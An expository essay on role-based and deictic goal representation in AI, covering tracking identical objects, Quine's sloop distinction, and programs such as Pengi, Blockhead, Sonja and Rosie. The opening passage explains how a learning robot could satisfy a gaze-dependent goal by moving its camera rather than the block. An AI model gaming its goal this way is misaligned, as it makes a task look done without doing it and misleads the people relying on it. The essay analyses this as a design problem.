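That a camera movement alone can achieve "the block I am looking at is on the tray" follows from the way Agre and Horswill model gaze, although they don't discuss it. They add the direction of gaze to the state of the world as a number d, which gives the object in view:

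π_gaze(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, d) = s_d.

Here s₁ is the state of the first object, s₂ that of the second, and so on. Suppose that block 1 is on the table, block 2 is on the tray, and the robot is looking at block 1. The full state is (table, tray, 1), and the goal is false because s₁ is "table". Three pushes would change the state to (tray, tray, 1). One camera movement from the original state would change it to (table, tray, 2), making the goal true although no block has moved. A learner with a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal would value the camera movement at 1 and the three pushes at 0.81, so it would learn to move the camera instead of pushing the block.

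A role defined by physical contact is harder to satisfy in this way, but the arm could still go over to the tray and nudge block 2, which would then be the-block-I'm-pushing. A kind-based goal removes gaze from the matter altogether. In this example, however, block 2 already satisfies such a goal, so the robot has nothing to do. If the person wants block 1 moved, the robot has to look up the role once, when it receives the goal, and keep the result:

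ON(R(w₀, d₀, 0), TRAY).

After that, moving the camera or touching another block doesn't help. But the robot has to keep track of block 1, much as if the person had given it a name.

### Two identical mugs

Two identical white mugs stand 20 cm apart on an office counter. MUG-1 belongs to the robot's owner and is under the spout of the coffee machine. MUG-2 belongs to a colleague. The robot receives a goal that requires putting a mug on the tray, then turns away to fetch milk. While its camera points elsewhere, the colleague swaps the mugs. In the role-based versions below, the role is the-mug-I'm-filling, and the robot finds the mug by looking under the spout.

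| Goal | What the robot does after the swap | Has it achieved the goal? | Errors it could detect | Error it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-based: MUG-1 is on the tray | Takes MUG-2, because its record places MUG-1 under the spout | No | No mug at the recorded place; a mug that looks different | The swap |
| Kind-based: some mug is on the tray | Takes either mug | Yes | No mug in view; something other than a mug in the gripper | None about which mug it took, since either will do |
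| Role-based, looked up when the robot acts | Takes MUG-2, which is now under the spout | Yes | Nothing under the spout; two mugs under it | None about which mug it took, unless the person meant a particular one |
| Role-based, looked up when the robot received the goal | Takes MUG-2, because it remembers the mug under the spout | No | The same as for the identity-based goal | The swap |

The owner gets the wrong mug in every row except the kind-based one, where a random choice is right half the time. But if people swap the mugs during a fraction p of the robot's absences, relying on the remembered place delivers the owner's mug in a fraction 1 − p of cases, which is better than guessing when p is below one half.

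Broxvall and colleagues tested a robot on a similar problem, with two identical gas bottles. The robot picked out one, left the room and came back. It had been estimating its position from the movement of its wheels, and the errors had added up until it could no longer tell which bottle was the one it had picked out. The planner had the robot re-estimate its position, and it then went to the correct bottle. This method works only if the bottles stay in place. If someone had swapped them, the robot would have gone to the wrong bottle without detecting any ambiguity.

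Photographs of the owner's mug don't help either. In the system that Lee and colleagues built for requests such as "bring my cup", each reference photograph counts as a vote for the most similar cup in view, and the software breaks ties by picking the cup with the highest average similarity. Chance differences in lighting or angle could therefore decide between identical mugs, and the procedure cannot report that two mugs are indistinguishable. In their single-camera simulations, highlighting the wrong object accounted for 13.1% of failures on one robot and 21.4% on another. The highlight could stay on the wrong object for the whole trial, with the arm consistently acting on it.

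The robot might instead keep the mugs in view. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, give a condition under which a video contains enough information to tell identical objects apart. If no object moves farther than d between one frame and the next (here d is a distance), and Δ is the smallest separation between any two objects, then

2d < Δ.

For mugs 20 cm apart, each must move less than 10 cm between images. If the colleague's hands move at half a metre per second, the camera must take more than five images a second. If the robot turns away for the whole swap, each mug moves 20 cm between the last image before it and the first one after, so 2d is 40 cm, the condition fails, and no analysis of the images can recover which mug is which.

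When the condition holds, machines can now do the tracking. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. The models that Liu and Lee tested in early 2026 did little better than chance, but later ones do much better. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning at length before it answered, found the ball in 96% of three-cup games with five swaps. With 16 swaps, its score fell to 34%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 84% to 78%. A small model that Ye and colleagues designed to carry information from each moment of the video to the next scored 100% with five swaps and 91% with 16. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a set of memory tests for robots, includes a version in which the robot has to touch the right cup after the shuffle. So a robot that watches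 the counter continuously may follow the owner's mug through many swaps, but it can't fetch the milk while it watches.

### A certain sloop, or any sloop

It may seem that the identity-based goal is simply the most accurate of the three, and that engineers use the others because tracking is hard. An old distinction in philosophy suggests otherwise. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, pointed out that "I want a sloop" has two meanings. There may be a certain sloop that the speaker wants, which Quine called the relational sense:

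there is an x such that x is a sloop and I wish that I have x.

Or the speaker may want "mere relief from slooplessness", which is the notional sense:

I wish that there is an x such that x is a sloop and I have x.

The two readings use the same words and differ only in where "there is an x" appears. A sailor who wants back the sloop she learned on will be disappointed by another of the same design, but a sailor who wants any sloop will not. This difference would remain even if both sailors had perfect eyesight and complete records of every boat in the harbour.

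The identity-based and kind-based goals differ in the same way. A robot with flawless tracking could deliver MUG-1 every time and still not know whether MUG-2 would have done as well, because that depends on what the owner wants. If she just wants coffee, an identity-based goal is a mistake even when the robot achieves it, because the robot may spend ten minutes looking for MUG-1 while MUG-2 is ready to use.

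A role-based goal, such as putting the-mug-I'm-filling on the tray, can be relational or notional. If the robot looks up the role when it receives the goal, the goal is relational: there is an x such that the robot is now filling x, and x should be on the tray. If the robot looks up the role when it acts, the goal is notional: the tray should hold whatever the robot is filling by then. The phrase doesn't determine which meaning applies, so the person giving the goal or the designer has to choose.

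Quine also found a difficulty with the relational sense. In his example, Ralph suspects that a man in a brown hat is a spy. He also knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach and doesn't suspect. Ralph doesn't realize that both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, so whether he believes that Ortcutt is a spy depends on how one describes Ortcutt. Quine therefore rewrote relational belief as a relation between Ralph, the property of being a spy, and Ortcutt himself. He treated wishes the same way, so that wanting a certain sloop relates the speaker, the property of being had by the speaker, and the sloop.

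A robot can be in Ralph's position. Suppose it is told to wash the-mug-on-the-desk and to leave the-mug-my-owner-is-drinking-from alone. The instructions look compatible, but they conflict if one mug fills both roles. The robot will discover this only if it checks whether the roles pick out the same object.

### Conventions that keep roles clear

Agre considered the objection that roles suit Pengi only because all the bees in its game are alike, and that a program might have to keep track of one especially dangerous bee. He replied that naming the bee is easy but tracking it is hard, since anyone who tries to follow one particular monster in a video game will find it nearly impossible. In ordinary life, he argued, things that people can't tell apart are usually interchangeable, and when an object matters for a reason that isn't obvious, people mark it or put it in a special place. He accepted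 that proper names are sometimes useful, but regarded them as a complicated part of language, not a basic element of representation.

The reply suits kitchens better than the game. A player can't paint a bee or put it in a drawer, and Agre acknowledged elsewhere that a player in this game can't use special places or pockets to keep track of things. The claim that following one object among many look-alikes is next to impossible was about people, and the shell-game results show that it no longer holds for machines in general. But the central idea, that people arrange their surroundings so that they rarely need to track individuals, doesn't depend on that claim.

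Agre and Horswill developed this idea in *Lifeworld Analysis*. A lifeworld is an environment described in terms of the customary ways of using it. A cat and a person may share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds, because they use the cupboards and the spaces under the chairs differently. In their hospital example, nobody can see whether an object is sterile, so staff assume that a tongue depressor is clean if it is wrapped in paper and dirty if it is in the bin. Two depressors that look alike can thus fill different roles without anyone keeping track of either one. A driver can also think of the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car instead of FLASHLIGHT-13, because the driver always puts the flashlight back there, uses it only for its intended purposes and keeps its batteries fresh.

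Their program Toast shows how much an agent can do with such habits. At each step, Toast chooses something that is already cooking and looks up the next action in a table. If the action needs a tool, it finds one of the right type, and cleans it first if it is dirty. The program stores no plan and no model of the kitchen. In one run it received orders for an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, and also had to set the table and clean up. It made the toast while butter was melting for the omelette.

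Since Toast has no memory, which egg belongs to a task has to be determined from the state of the kitchen. In the original version, an egg belonged to a cooking task if it was no longer whole. A later version went by location instead, using the rule about the counter and refrigerator. Agre and Horswill also describe a cook with two separate workspaces and one egg in each. The cook turns around from time to time and works on whichever egg is in front of it, so the direction it faces determines which egg fills the role. They proved that the cook will finish both eggs as long as it keeps doing some cooking and some turning.

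Under the original convention, the robot could even detect the swap in the mug example. If it had half filled MUG-1 before turning away, it would return to find an empty mug under the spout and a half-full one beside it, and could recognize the half-full mug as the one it had been filling.

### Where the conventions fail

Toast never has to deal with another cook. If a visitor left an idle egg on the counter, it would count as part of an order under the location rule, and Toast would cook it. Agre and Horswill recognized that conventions weaken as more people share a space. A person can control what is in her own pockets or on her own desk, but in a shared kitchen she depends on practices such as telling others when one borrows their things. Public places offer even fewer guarantees. Agre and Horswill also noted that people often improvise, for instance by prying open a lid with the handle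 of a spoon. Agre's paperweight was one such improvisation, and no convention about mugs would have covered it.

Ownership is a harder problem because it depends on the past. MUG-1 is the owner's because she bought it or someone gave it to her, which its current appearance and position may not show. According to *EgoAsk* (2026), which describes a system for teaching household robots about personal objects, vision-language models can't reliably infer such facts from appearance. The system therefore shares the user's view through smart glasses and asks questions. While someone pours coffee, it may ask whose cup this is, and learn that the user has her coffee in it every morning. The robot learns about ownership from this, but if an identical cup is in the cupboard, it still has to keep track of which cup the answer was about.

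Of Agre's two suggestions, a mark and a special place, the mark works better here. If the owner's mug is kept on the left-hand hook and somebody hangs the other mug there, the robot takes the wrong one without detecting the error. A sticker avoids this problem because it moves with the mug. Liu and Lee point out that when every object has a unique visible feature, following an object through a video only requires searching the picture for that feature. The robot can therefore look away for any length of time. The goal is also easier to write, since "the mug with the blue sticker" describes only one object. If the owner won't have a sticker on her mug and colleagues keep moving it, the robot must either watch it continuously or ask someone who knows which mug is hers.

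## Pengi: a hand-built player with no names for objects

Agre and Chapman built Pengi to play Pengo, an arcade game from the early 1980s that Chapman rewrote from memory. The game rules out most of the conventions that keep roles clear in a kitchen, so Pengi has to keep track of things by watching them.

The player uses a joystick and a button to control a penguin hunted by bees on a board full of ice cubes. When the penguin or a bee kicks a cube, the cube slides horizontally or vertically and kills any bee or penguin it hits. If it hits another cube, it stops. Kicking cubes is the penguin's only weapon, but a bee can also sting the penguin at close range. The bees move as fast as the penguin and tend to head towards it, though every few seconds they change direction at random. They kick a cube at the penguin if they happen to be in the right place, but don't try to get there. The player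 wins by killing all the bees.

### What the markers hold

Pengi has two main parts, a visual system and a central system. The visual system can perform about twenty fixed operations on the picture of the board, such as putting a marker on a bee, testing whether two markers are in line, or checking whether the space between two marked objects is empty. The central system, which decides what to do, consists of several hundred logic gates, simple circuit elements that switch on or off depending on their inputs. An AND gate, for example, is on only when all its inputs are on. The central system has no memory elements, so in every cycle of the game's clock it works only from the signals the visual system supplies. It responds with requests for more visual operations, and three wires carry its choice of joystick position and kick.

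Instead of a list of named objects, such as BEE-34 and ICE-CUBE-61, Pengi has six markers. A simple attack uses four of them:

| Marker | What it rests on | When it moves to something else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The penguin | Never, after the first cycle of the game |
| 1 | The current bee, which Pengi is either attacking or running away from | When marker 2 finds a bee that matters more |
| 2 | Moving objects near the penguin, one after another | Continually, whenever the necessary operations are free |
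| 3 | An ice cube that the penguin might kick at the current bee | When the cube turns out to be unsuitable |

Marker 2 looks for a new object every other cycle, because Pengi needs the cycles in between to test what it has found. If the object is a bee and is clearly nearer to the penguin than the current bee, marker 1 jumps to it and follows it. The simplified circuit that Agre published compares bees only by nearness, although he also wanted Pengi to consider how dangerous or how easy to attack each bee was.

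When marker 1 jumps to another bee, Pengi keeps no lasting record of which one it was following before.

Pengi can act differently on identical sensor readings because its markers stay in place from one cycle to the next, so it isn't a pure stimulus-response machine. Chapman (1989) made this point in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replying to a critic, Matthew Ginsberg. Suppose that two bees are equally far from the penguin, one on the left and one on the right. Pengi looks for a cube to kick at whichever bee marker 1 is on, even though the picture on the screen is the same in both cases.

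The designers added one more form of memory by keeping the result of each visual operation available for an extra cycle. Without it, the central system couldn't interpret the responses to its requests. A signal meaning "these two are close together" might refer to a bee and a cube or to the penguin and a cube, and the central system has no other record of which pair the request concerned.

The markers also give Pengi some inertia. When a lot is happening, the visual operations may be too busy for marker 2 to move on, and a bee that Pengi hasn't checked can reach the penguin and sting it. Agre said he often lost the game the same way.

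### Entities and aspects on the board

When one of Pengi's entities is a physical object, it usually has a marker on it. Its aspects are signals on wires. Examples include:

- **the-bee-I-am-attacking**, with the aspect the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me.
- **the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-ice-cube-next-to-me**. One of its aspects is that the bee is closer to the cube than the penguin is. This is urgent, since the bee could get there first and kick the cube at the penguin. Another aspect is that the bee is moving away from the cube, which makes the situation less urgent.
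- **the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking**, where "I" really stands for the penguin that Pengi controls.
- **the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with**, which Pengi uses when it moves one cube up against another.

In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman explained to Marick that the same bee can be a target at one moment and a threat at the next, depending on whether the bee or the penguin is closer to the cube between them.

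Agre rejected the alternative of having the program describe only the objects within a certain radius of the penguin, because a bee can kick a cube from any distance. A distant bee in line with a cube and the penguin is therefore relevant, while a nearer bee behind several cubes may not be.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose that marker 0 is on the penguin and marker 1 is on a bee. Pengi drops marker 3 on one nearby cube after another and tests each. In Agre's simplified circuit, a cube passes if the following signal is on:

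USABLE = FREE and not MOVING and not (BEE-NEARER and BEE-COMING and not ALIGNED).

FREE means that nothing is between the cube and the bee, and MOVING means that the cube is already sliding. The part in brackets covers the danger that the bee will reach the cube first. It is true if the bee may be nearer to the cube than the penguin is, the bee is heading for the cube, and the penguin isn't yet in line with the cube. Not counting the circuits that supply these signals, the test takes two AND gates and three inverters, which turn "on" into "off" and vice versa.

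Once Pengi has a usable cube, three rules govern the penguin:

1. If the penguin isn't in line with the cube, move it into line.
2. If it is in line, move it towards the cube.
3. If it is next to the cube, kick.

Although the rules look like a sequence, the circuit tests all the conditions in every cycle instead of counting steps. These conditions include whether the bee is still in line with the cube and whether the way is still clear. If the bee flies off to one side, the conditions for attacking it are no longer true, and Pengi stops the attack without having to cancel anything.

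*Situated Activity* gives an even simpler example of the same design. One rule is to run away when a bee is chasing the penguin, and another is to kick through any wall the penguin runs into. Together they can produce a long escape that alternates between running and kicking, although neither rule includes any repetition.

### The two-cube trick

Often no cube is in line with the bee. Waiting for the bee to move into line takes time, so a good player moves a cube into line instead. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) uses this trick to compare Pengi with a planner.

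For example, suppose the bee is in column 6, row 8, counting columns from the left and rows from the top. The projectile is a cube in column 2, row 3, and the stop cube is in column 7, row 3. The penguin stands to the left of the projectile and kicks it to the right. The projectile slides along row 3, hits the stop cube and comes to rest in column 6, five rows above the bee. The penguin can then walk around to the top of the projectile and kick it down the column.

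A planner would produce a four-step plan: go to the left side of the projectile, kick it, go to its top, and kick it again. Another part of the program would carry out the steps in order while checking a long list of things that could have made the plan invalid. That part would make the final kick because it had reached step four.

Pengi uses its visual operations to check that both paths are clear and that the stop cube is in the right place. Agre and Chapman call this visualization. It works directly on the picture of the board, so Pengi doesn't need to simulate the moves in a separate model. If the arrangement is right, the central system sends the penguin to the left side of the projectile to kick it.

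After the kick, one marker tracks the sliding cube. The central system has the direction of the slide as a signal, so it can request an operation that starts at this marker, moves right across the empty squares, and drops a second marker on the first thing in the way. That thing is the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with. Pengi can then use further operations to register aspects of this cube, such as its direction from the bee, which it receives only as signals and not as column numbers.

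When the projectile stops, it is a stationary cube in line with the bee, with free space between them. The three rules for an ordinary attack now apply, so the penguin goes to the top of the cube and kicks. It would do the same if a bee had kicked the cube there. Each action creates the conditions for the next, so the sequence doesn't have to be stored.

The difference between the two programs matters because the bee keeps moving. After the first kick, the penguin is in column 1, row 3, and has to walk six squares, one up and five across, to get to the top of the projectile. The bee can also move six squares in that time. Suppose it has moved just one column to the right. The last kick in the plan would now miss, and the planner would need a new plan. But the stop cube is in column 7, directly above the bee's new position, so Pengi can put marker 3 on that cube and kick it instead. That cube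 becomes the projectile, and Pengi doesn't have to work out what went wrong.

Agre and Chapman reported that Pengi regularly dropped a routine when something got in the way, switched to another when an opportunity arose, and combined its routines in useful ways they hadn't anticipated. But they had foreseen the two-cube trick and built the circuitry for it. A planner with enough time might discover a three-cube trick its programmers had never thought of, while Pengi could perform one only if its existing rules happened to lead from each step to the next.

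### Where the goal is

Agre and Chapman described Pengi's activity as directed towards concrete goals: killing certain bees, staying away from others, getting next to useful cubes, and ultimately winning. But Pengi doesn't receive these goals as input, and its central system has no place to store the larger goal it is pursuing. The designers worked out which actions tend to win in which situations, and wired the circuit to take them.

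To win, Pengi must kill all the bees, but none of the entities Agre described covers all of them at once. Pengi attacks the current bee, and once that bee is dead, marker 2 can find another. If this continues long enough, no bees are left and the game is over. Pengi can therefore achieve the goal of winning without being able to represent it.

This limits what we can learn from Pengi about specifying goals. Suppose someone wanted the penguin to drive the bees into a corner without killing them. Pengi has no way to take this goal as input, so its designers would have to disable the rule for kicking cubes at bees, add an entity such as the-corner-I-am-driving-the-bee-towards, write visual routines to find it, and decide which rules take priority when they conflict. A planner could accept the goal as a line of text, such as IN(BEE-34, CORNER), but something would then have to keep track of BEE-34,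 and the planner would have to find a plan before the bees moved.

Pengi thus uses roles mainly to describe the situation. Its closest thing to a role-based goal is its built-in aim of hitting the-bee-I-am-attacking. The designers wanted this role to pass from bee to bee, since winning requires killing all of them. Pengi never has to work out which bee a person meant.

Chapman saw this as a difference in purpose. Planners solve problems that have a definite end, he wrote, while Pengi is designed to "lead a life" in a world where new opportunities keep arising. He accepted that many tasks require plans. Agre and Chapman thought that even a harder version of Pengo might require one, for example to explain which bees to attack and when. They expected such a plan to resemble natural language, and Pengi would have had to interpret it based on what was on the screen.

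### How well Pengi played

Agre judged that Pengi was a little better at the game than he was. It won from time to time and usually put up a good fight. He gave no win rate or number of games, so this is only his impression. Agre and Chapman called its play "pretty decent", but wrote that they had only partly built the network and that Pengi regularly did silly things in situations they hadn't yet wired it for.

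Chapman later judged Pengi more harshly, telling Marick that it was much worse than a reasonably competent human player, although it could track more moving objects than people can. The two judgements are compatible, because Agre considered himself a beginner and Chapman an expert. Chapman also explained that Pengi never got much better because he and Agre abandoned it. They had planned to add many more routines after publishing the 1987 paper, but Agre had to finish his PhD and Chapman wanted to take the research in a different direction.

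No planner's score is available for comparison. Chapman wrote in 1989 that no planner could survive in Pengo, and he told Marick that the game was far too complex and changed too fast for planning on the computers of the time. His argument is plausible for the 1980s, but it doesn't show how much of Pengi's success came from using roles. Pengi differed from a planner in other ways, including its fast circuit and hand-written tactics, and a program that gave each bee a name could have used similar tactics.

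### What the designers had to supply

The hardest part of building the circuit was sharing the visual operations. Pengi might need to check whether a bee is close to one cube and, in the same cycle, whether the penguin is close to another, but a single copy of the operation can check only one of these at a time. The designers gave some requests priority over others. Where this became too complicated, they duplicated the operation, and Agre admitted that they made one of the duplicates because they lacked the patience to work out how to share. Removing names therefore created a scheduling problem that grows with the number of relations Pengi has to monitor at once.

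A more serious limitation is that Pengi's visual system doesn't process images. It looks up the positions of objects inside the game program and calculates what each visual operation would have found, so it can tell bees, penguins and cubes apart without recognizing them. Agre defended this by pointing out that the original arcade game gave them distinct colours, shapes and movements, but acknowledged that the simulation skipped some important problems in vision. He had criticized planners for working only in simulated worlds that shared their symbols, and Pengi gets similar help, since the game program presumably has its own record for each bee and a marker can follow that record without error. Pengi shows that a program can choose sensible actions using only roles once something else has found and tracked the objects, but it provides little evidence about how hard it would be to find and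 track them with a camera.

The game is also unusually easy to observe because Pengi can always see the whole board. No one can swap two bees unseen, whereas a robot that has to turn away from the mugs to fetch milk could miss such a swap.

The designers chose all the entities and wrote all the visual routines themselves. Agre said that choosing the entities was hard only because it was hard to understand the game in detail. Pengi can't revise these choices. Agre expected it to cope with small changes in how the bees fly, but after a large change it would need new entities and aspects, which it can't create. Chapman listed what he considered the best criticisms of Pengi: it is specific to one game, it doesn't improve with practice, and it is blind to certain kinds of new situation. He thought a program that could learn new skills from practice might overcome all three.

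## Blockhead and Sonja: copying a model stack and following instructions

Pengi's designers wired its circuit by hand for one game. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that the circuit for a harder task would usually be too large to build. He was criticizing universal plans, Marcel Schoppers's term for rules that assign an action to every situation a robot could be in. A robot with such a plan can read its sensors and look up the action instead of reasoning while it acts. Ginsberg treated Pengi as an approximate universal plan, which sometimes assigns a poor action.

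### The counting argument

Suppose that a robot has n sensors, each either on or off, and only has to decide whether to act. There are 2ⁿ combinations of readings, and a plan needs a yes or a no for each, so the number of different plans is

2^(2ⁿ).

That is 16 plans for two sensors and about 4.3 billion for five. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that someone could build from g logic gates. Each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types. The circuit has 2g + 1 connections, two into each gate and one to the output, and each can start at any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of circuits is therefore at most

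16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1).

If there are fewer circuits of a given size than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates a typical plan needs grows exponentially with the number of sensors. By his formulas, circuits must have about 31,000 gates before there are enough of them for all the plans with 20 sensors, and about 15 billion gates with 40 sensors.

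The proof assumes that every combination of readings can occur, and that the readings contain everything the robot needs to choose its action. Ginsberg accepted that some plans are much smaller than the typical one. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "You should take action 1 now", and the circuit would need almost no gates because the sensor would already have computed the action.

Ginsberg's example of a task that is hard for a universal plan was stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and the plan needs an action for each. Nils Nilsson had found a compact plan for this task, but only by assuming two special sensors. One reported how much of the word was already in place, and the other reported which block to move first to uncover a given block. Ginsberg thought it hardly surprising that these sensors made the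 problem manageable.

He thought it was practical for robots to prepare in advance for likely situations, but not for every situation. He found Agre and Chapman's approach reasonable for video games, where quick reactions matter, but too inflexible for tasks in which an agent should do better by thinking longer.

### Structure and state

One of Chapman's two replies was that real tasks have structure. The counting argument is about arbitrary functions, most of which have no regularities for a circuit to exploit. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image needs exponentially many gates in the number of pixels. Ginsberg had relied on a similar idea himself. A planning program also runs on gates, so he had to explain why his argument didn't rule out planning too, and part of his answer was that the environment behaves predictably. The two therefore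 disagreed mainly about how much structure tasks like the fruitcake problem have.

The other reply concerned state, meaning whatever a system retains from one moment to the next. Pengi keeps some state in its markers, but a universal plan has none. Chapman cited a result by John Tsotsos about visual search. With no state and no limits on what the image may contain, the search needs exponentially many circuit elements, but with a small amount of state it needs only a number proportional to the number of pixels. Ginsberg's proof still holds for plans without state, but it doesn't apply to Pengi.

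### Copying a word with five markers

To support these replies, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a slightly more general form of the fruitcake problem. Blockhead copies the rightmost stack, so it can spell any word that somebody has already stacked as a model.

Blockhead's visual system can report whether a marker is on a block, on the table or in free space, and which letter is on a marked block. It can also put a marker on something that fits a description, move a marker a fixed distance, make it jump across free space to the next object, or move it to another marker's location. Its only physical action is to put the block under one marker on top of whatever is under another marker.

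Suppose that the model reads TEA from top to bottom, so its A is on the table. To its left, in order, are an A with an N on top of it, a single T and a single E. Blockhead uses five markers, which can be called the model, search, top, table and copy markers. The table marker stays on the table throughout. The others move as follows:

1. The model marker lands on an arbitrary block, say the N. It moves down one block at a time until it is on the table, then back up one, which puts it on the A below the N. It then jumps right to the T, the E and the bottom of the model. The next jump fails because nothing is further to the right, so Blockhead has found the stack to copy. The visual system reports that the marked block is an A.
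2. The search marker goes to a block with the same letter, in this case the A below the N.
3. The top marker starts on that block, moves up until it is in mid-air, and comes back down onto the N. Since the search and top markers are on different blocks, something is in the way, and Blockhead puts the N on the table. It then repeats the test, and this time both markers are on the A.
4. Blockhead puts the A at the copy marker, which starts on the table, and the copy marker moves onto the A.
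5. The model marker moves up one block to the E. Blockhead repeats steps 2 to 4 for the E and then for the T. When the model marker next moves up, it is in free space, so the copy is finished.

The markers supply the information that Nilsson got from his special sensors. The position of the model marker shows how much of the word is done, and the top marker indicates the block to move first. But Blockhead works out this information through a series of simple operations, most of which would be useful for other tasks.

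Blockhead's circuit has 152 gates. Chapman showed it solving a problem with 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, possible arrangements. The circuit can be so small because it doesn't distinguish most of these arrangements. When Blockhead uncovers a block, for example, it doesn't matter which blocks were on top. A conventional database with entries such as (ON B0648 B1673) would record all of them. A taller model requires more marker movements but no more gates.

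The goal is kind-based, since any block with the right letter will do. It comes from the model stack rather than the program, so a person can make Blockhead spell a different word by building a different model, whereas giving Pengi a different goal would require rewiring it. Blockhead also uses the model to determine what to do next. Psychologists have studied how people use the world in this way by having them copy patterns of coloured blocks.

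But a search for any block labelled A could also return the A in the model or one already in the copy, and Chapman's description doesn't explain what prevents this. Blockhead needs a spare block with the right letter, and whether a block is spare depends on its place in the task. A person who wanted a particular A in the copy would have no way to specify it.

Blockhead's reliance on state can also cause errors. Ginsberg described someone trying to stack blocks while a baby keeps moving them. If a baby took the top block off Blockhead's half-built copy, the copy marker could end up in mid-air, and none of the steps above would bring it back down. Chapman wrote that Blockhead acts correctly in every configuration of the blocks, but its correctness also depends on the markers being in the right places.

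Chapman acknowledged that Blockhead's visual system, like Pengi's, read the simulator's data directly instead of processing an image.

### Giving advice to Sonja

Chapman (1990), in *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, describes Sonja, a program that plays a video game called Amazon and takes instructions in English. He modelled Amazon on the arcade game Gauntlet. The player sees a dungeon from above and steers a warrior, the amazon, who collects amulets, knives and other items and fights ghosts and demons. Sonja can play alone as well as a competent human beginner. When several actions seem reasonable, however, it often can't determine which is best, and a human adviser can help.

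To find out what such advice is like, Chapman videotaped people playing in arcades. He transcribed about 300 remarks from an hour of play, averaging about five words each. Sonja's instructions are similarly short, but the adviser pauses the game and types them. Sonja has a table that links each of a few dozen permitted instructions to one or more switches in its circuit, and it doesn't analyse their grammar. "Get the amulet" turns on two switches, one in favour of looking for an amulet and one in favour of picking it up. Sonja could do both without advice, so the instruction only gives them more weight, and Sonja may still stop to fight a ghost on the way.

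The thesis's main example has three amulets, two inside a room and one outside, near the amazon. Sonja has already marked the one outside and is heading for it when the adviser types "Go in and get the amulet." The marked amulet doesn't fit the instruction, so Sonja searches for another. To test whether an amulet is in a room, Sonja spreads a colour outwards from it across the empty floor. The amulet is in a room if walls stop the colour on all sides, apart from short gaps that count as doorways, and outside if the colour reaches the edge of the screen. The lower of the two amulets inside passes the test, so Sonja looks for a gap in the wall and heads for it.

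A demon is blocking the doorway, and the adviser types "Use a knife." Knives in Amazon can kill monsters or force locks, so the instruction is ambiguous about the activity as well as the object. Sonja is already fighting the demon and therefore throws the knife at it. If Sonja had not been dealing with a demon, a door or a pile of bones, it would have looked for one.

Once the amazon is inside, Sonja turns her towards the lower amulet, but the adviser meant the upper one and types "No, the other one!" Sonja restarts its search for an amulet in a room and moves the marker to the upper one. The same words after "Get the demon" would make Sonja look for a different demon. If Sonja is following several instructions at once, it looks for a new object for each, so the adviser can't correct just one. Chapman called this an arbitrary decision, made because he had no good theory of what the words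 should mean in that case.

Sonja doesn't always have to search. If a marker is already on a stairwell when the adviser types "Head down those stairs", Sonja goes to that one. It also takes "the amulet" to be the one it has marked, if there is one. This works as long as Sonja and the adviser tend to pay attention to the same things. If nothing suitable is marked, Sonja often picks the nearest object of the right type. Chapman was surprised at how often this was good enough, and attributed it partly to the game, Amazon, in which one amulet is as good as another. In Pengo, by contrast, the use of an ice cube depends on what is around it.

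Sonja responds better when nothing fits an instruction than when too many things do. If it can't find an amulet, it prints "WHAT amulet?" and drops the instruction. If several amulets fit, it picks one without asking, and the adviser discovers the ambiguity only by watching where the amazon goes. A wrong choice is tolerable in the game because the amazon can turn around, but a robot might already have poured tea into the wrong cup by the time the adviser notices.

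Some of Sonja's instructions refer to the situation at the moment the adviser gives them, so Sonja looks up the reference once and keeps the result. After "Look out behind you!", Sonja immediately stores the direction behind the amazon, because the amazon may turn before Sonja has found the demon. Sonja also stores its choice of target for a knife, since it may have to deal with other monsters first.

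Sonja can keep only a few results, however. It has eight markers and must use one of them for amulets, other items, stairwells and piles of bones. Chapman expected it to do poorly when it needed to track both an amulet and a pile of bones.

### Rosie and the foam blocks

*Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Real-World Cognitive Agents* (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2013) describes Rosie, a later system that takes a similar approach and uses a robot arm and a camera to move small foam blocks around a table. Its software divides the camera image into objects and measures their colour, shape and size. Given "the red cylinder", Rosie retrieves the visual categories it has learned for "red" and "cylinder" and looks for an object that belongs to both. If it hasn't learned a word, it asks the instructor for examples. When an expression such as "it" may fit several objects,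 Rosie rules out any for which the action is impossible. In "open it", for instance, "it" can refer only to the stove or the pantry, two areas of the table with simulated doors. If more than one possibility remains, Rosie can ask a question, which Sonja never does.

Rosie is less deictic than Sonja because its memory contains a symbol, such as O12, for each object it sees. Its instructions can still depend heavily on the situation. The "indexical" in the paper's title comes from a psychological hypothesis that people understand a sentence by connecting its words to things and to what they can do with those things.

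### Hand-built programs as evidence

Blockhead copies stacks of blocks without names for individual objects, and Sonja follows brief instructions in a game without them, so neither task requires such names. Ginsberg had found that Schoppers's case lacked a reason to think that a task with a huge number of situations can have a small solution. Blockhead provides such a reason, but only for one task and with the help of state, which Ginsberg's definition excluded.

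Neither program shows that roles work better than names. Chapman didn't build a version of Sonja that named each amulet, so there is nothing to compare it with. He wrote that his thesis contained no experiments, and that programs in AI research mostly serve to illustrate an approach. At the time, he was the only person who had advised Sonja. It seemed to him that it usually followed instructions correctly and needed advice about as often as a human novice, but that the range of instructions was annoyingly limited.

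The designer of such a program can also adjust the task to suit it. Chapman spent well over half of his time on Sonja getting it to navigate the dungeon. He eventually redesigned the dungeon to contain only obstacles Sonja could get past. He regretted this but didn't consider it a real cheat, since navigation wasn't his subject.

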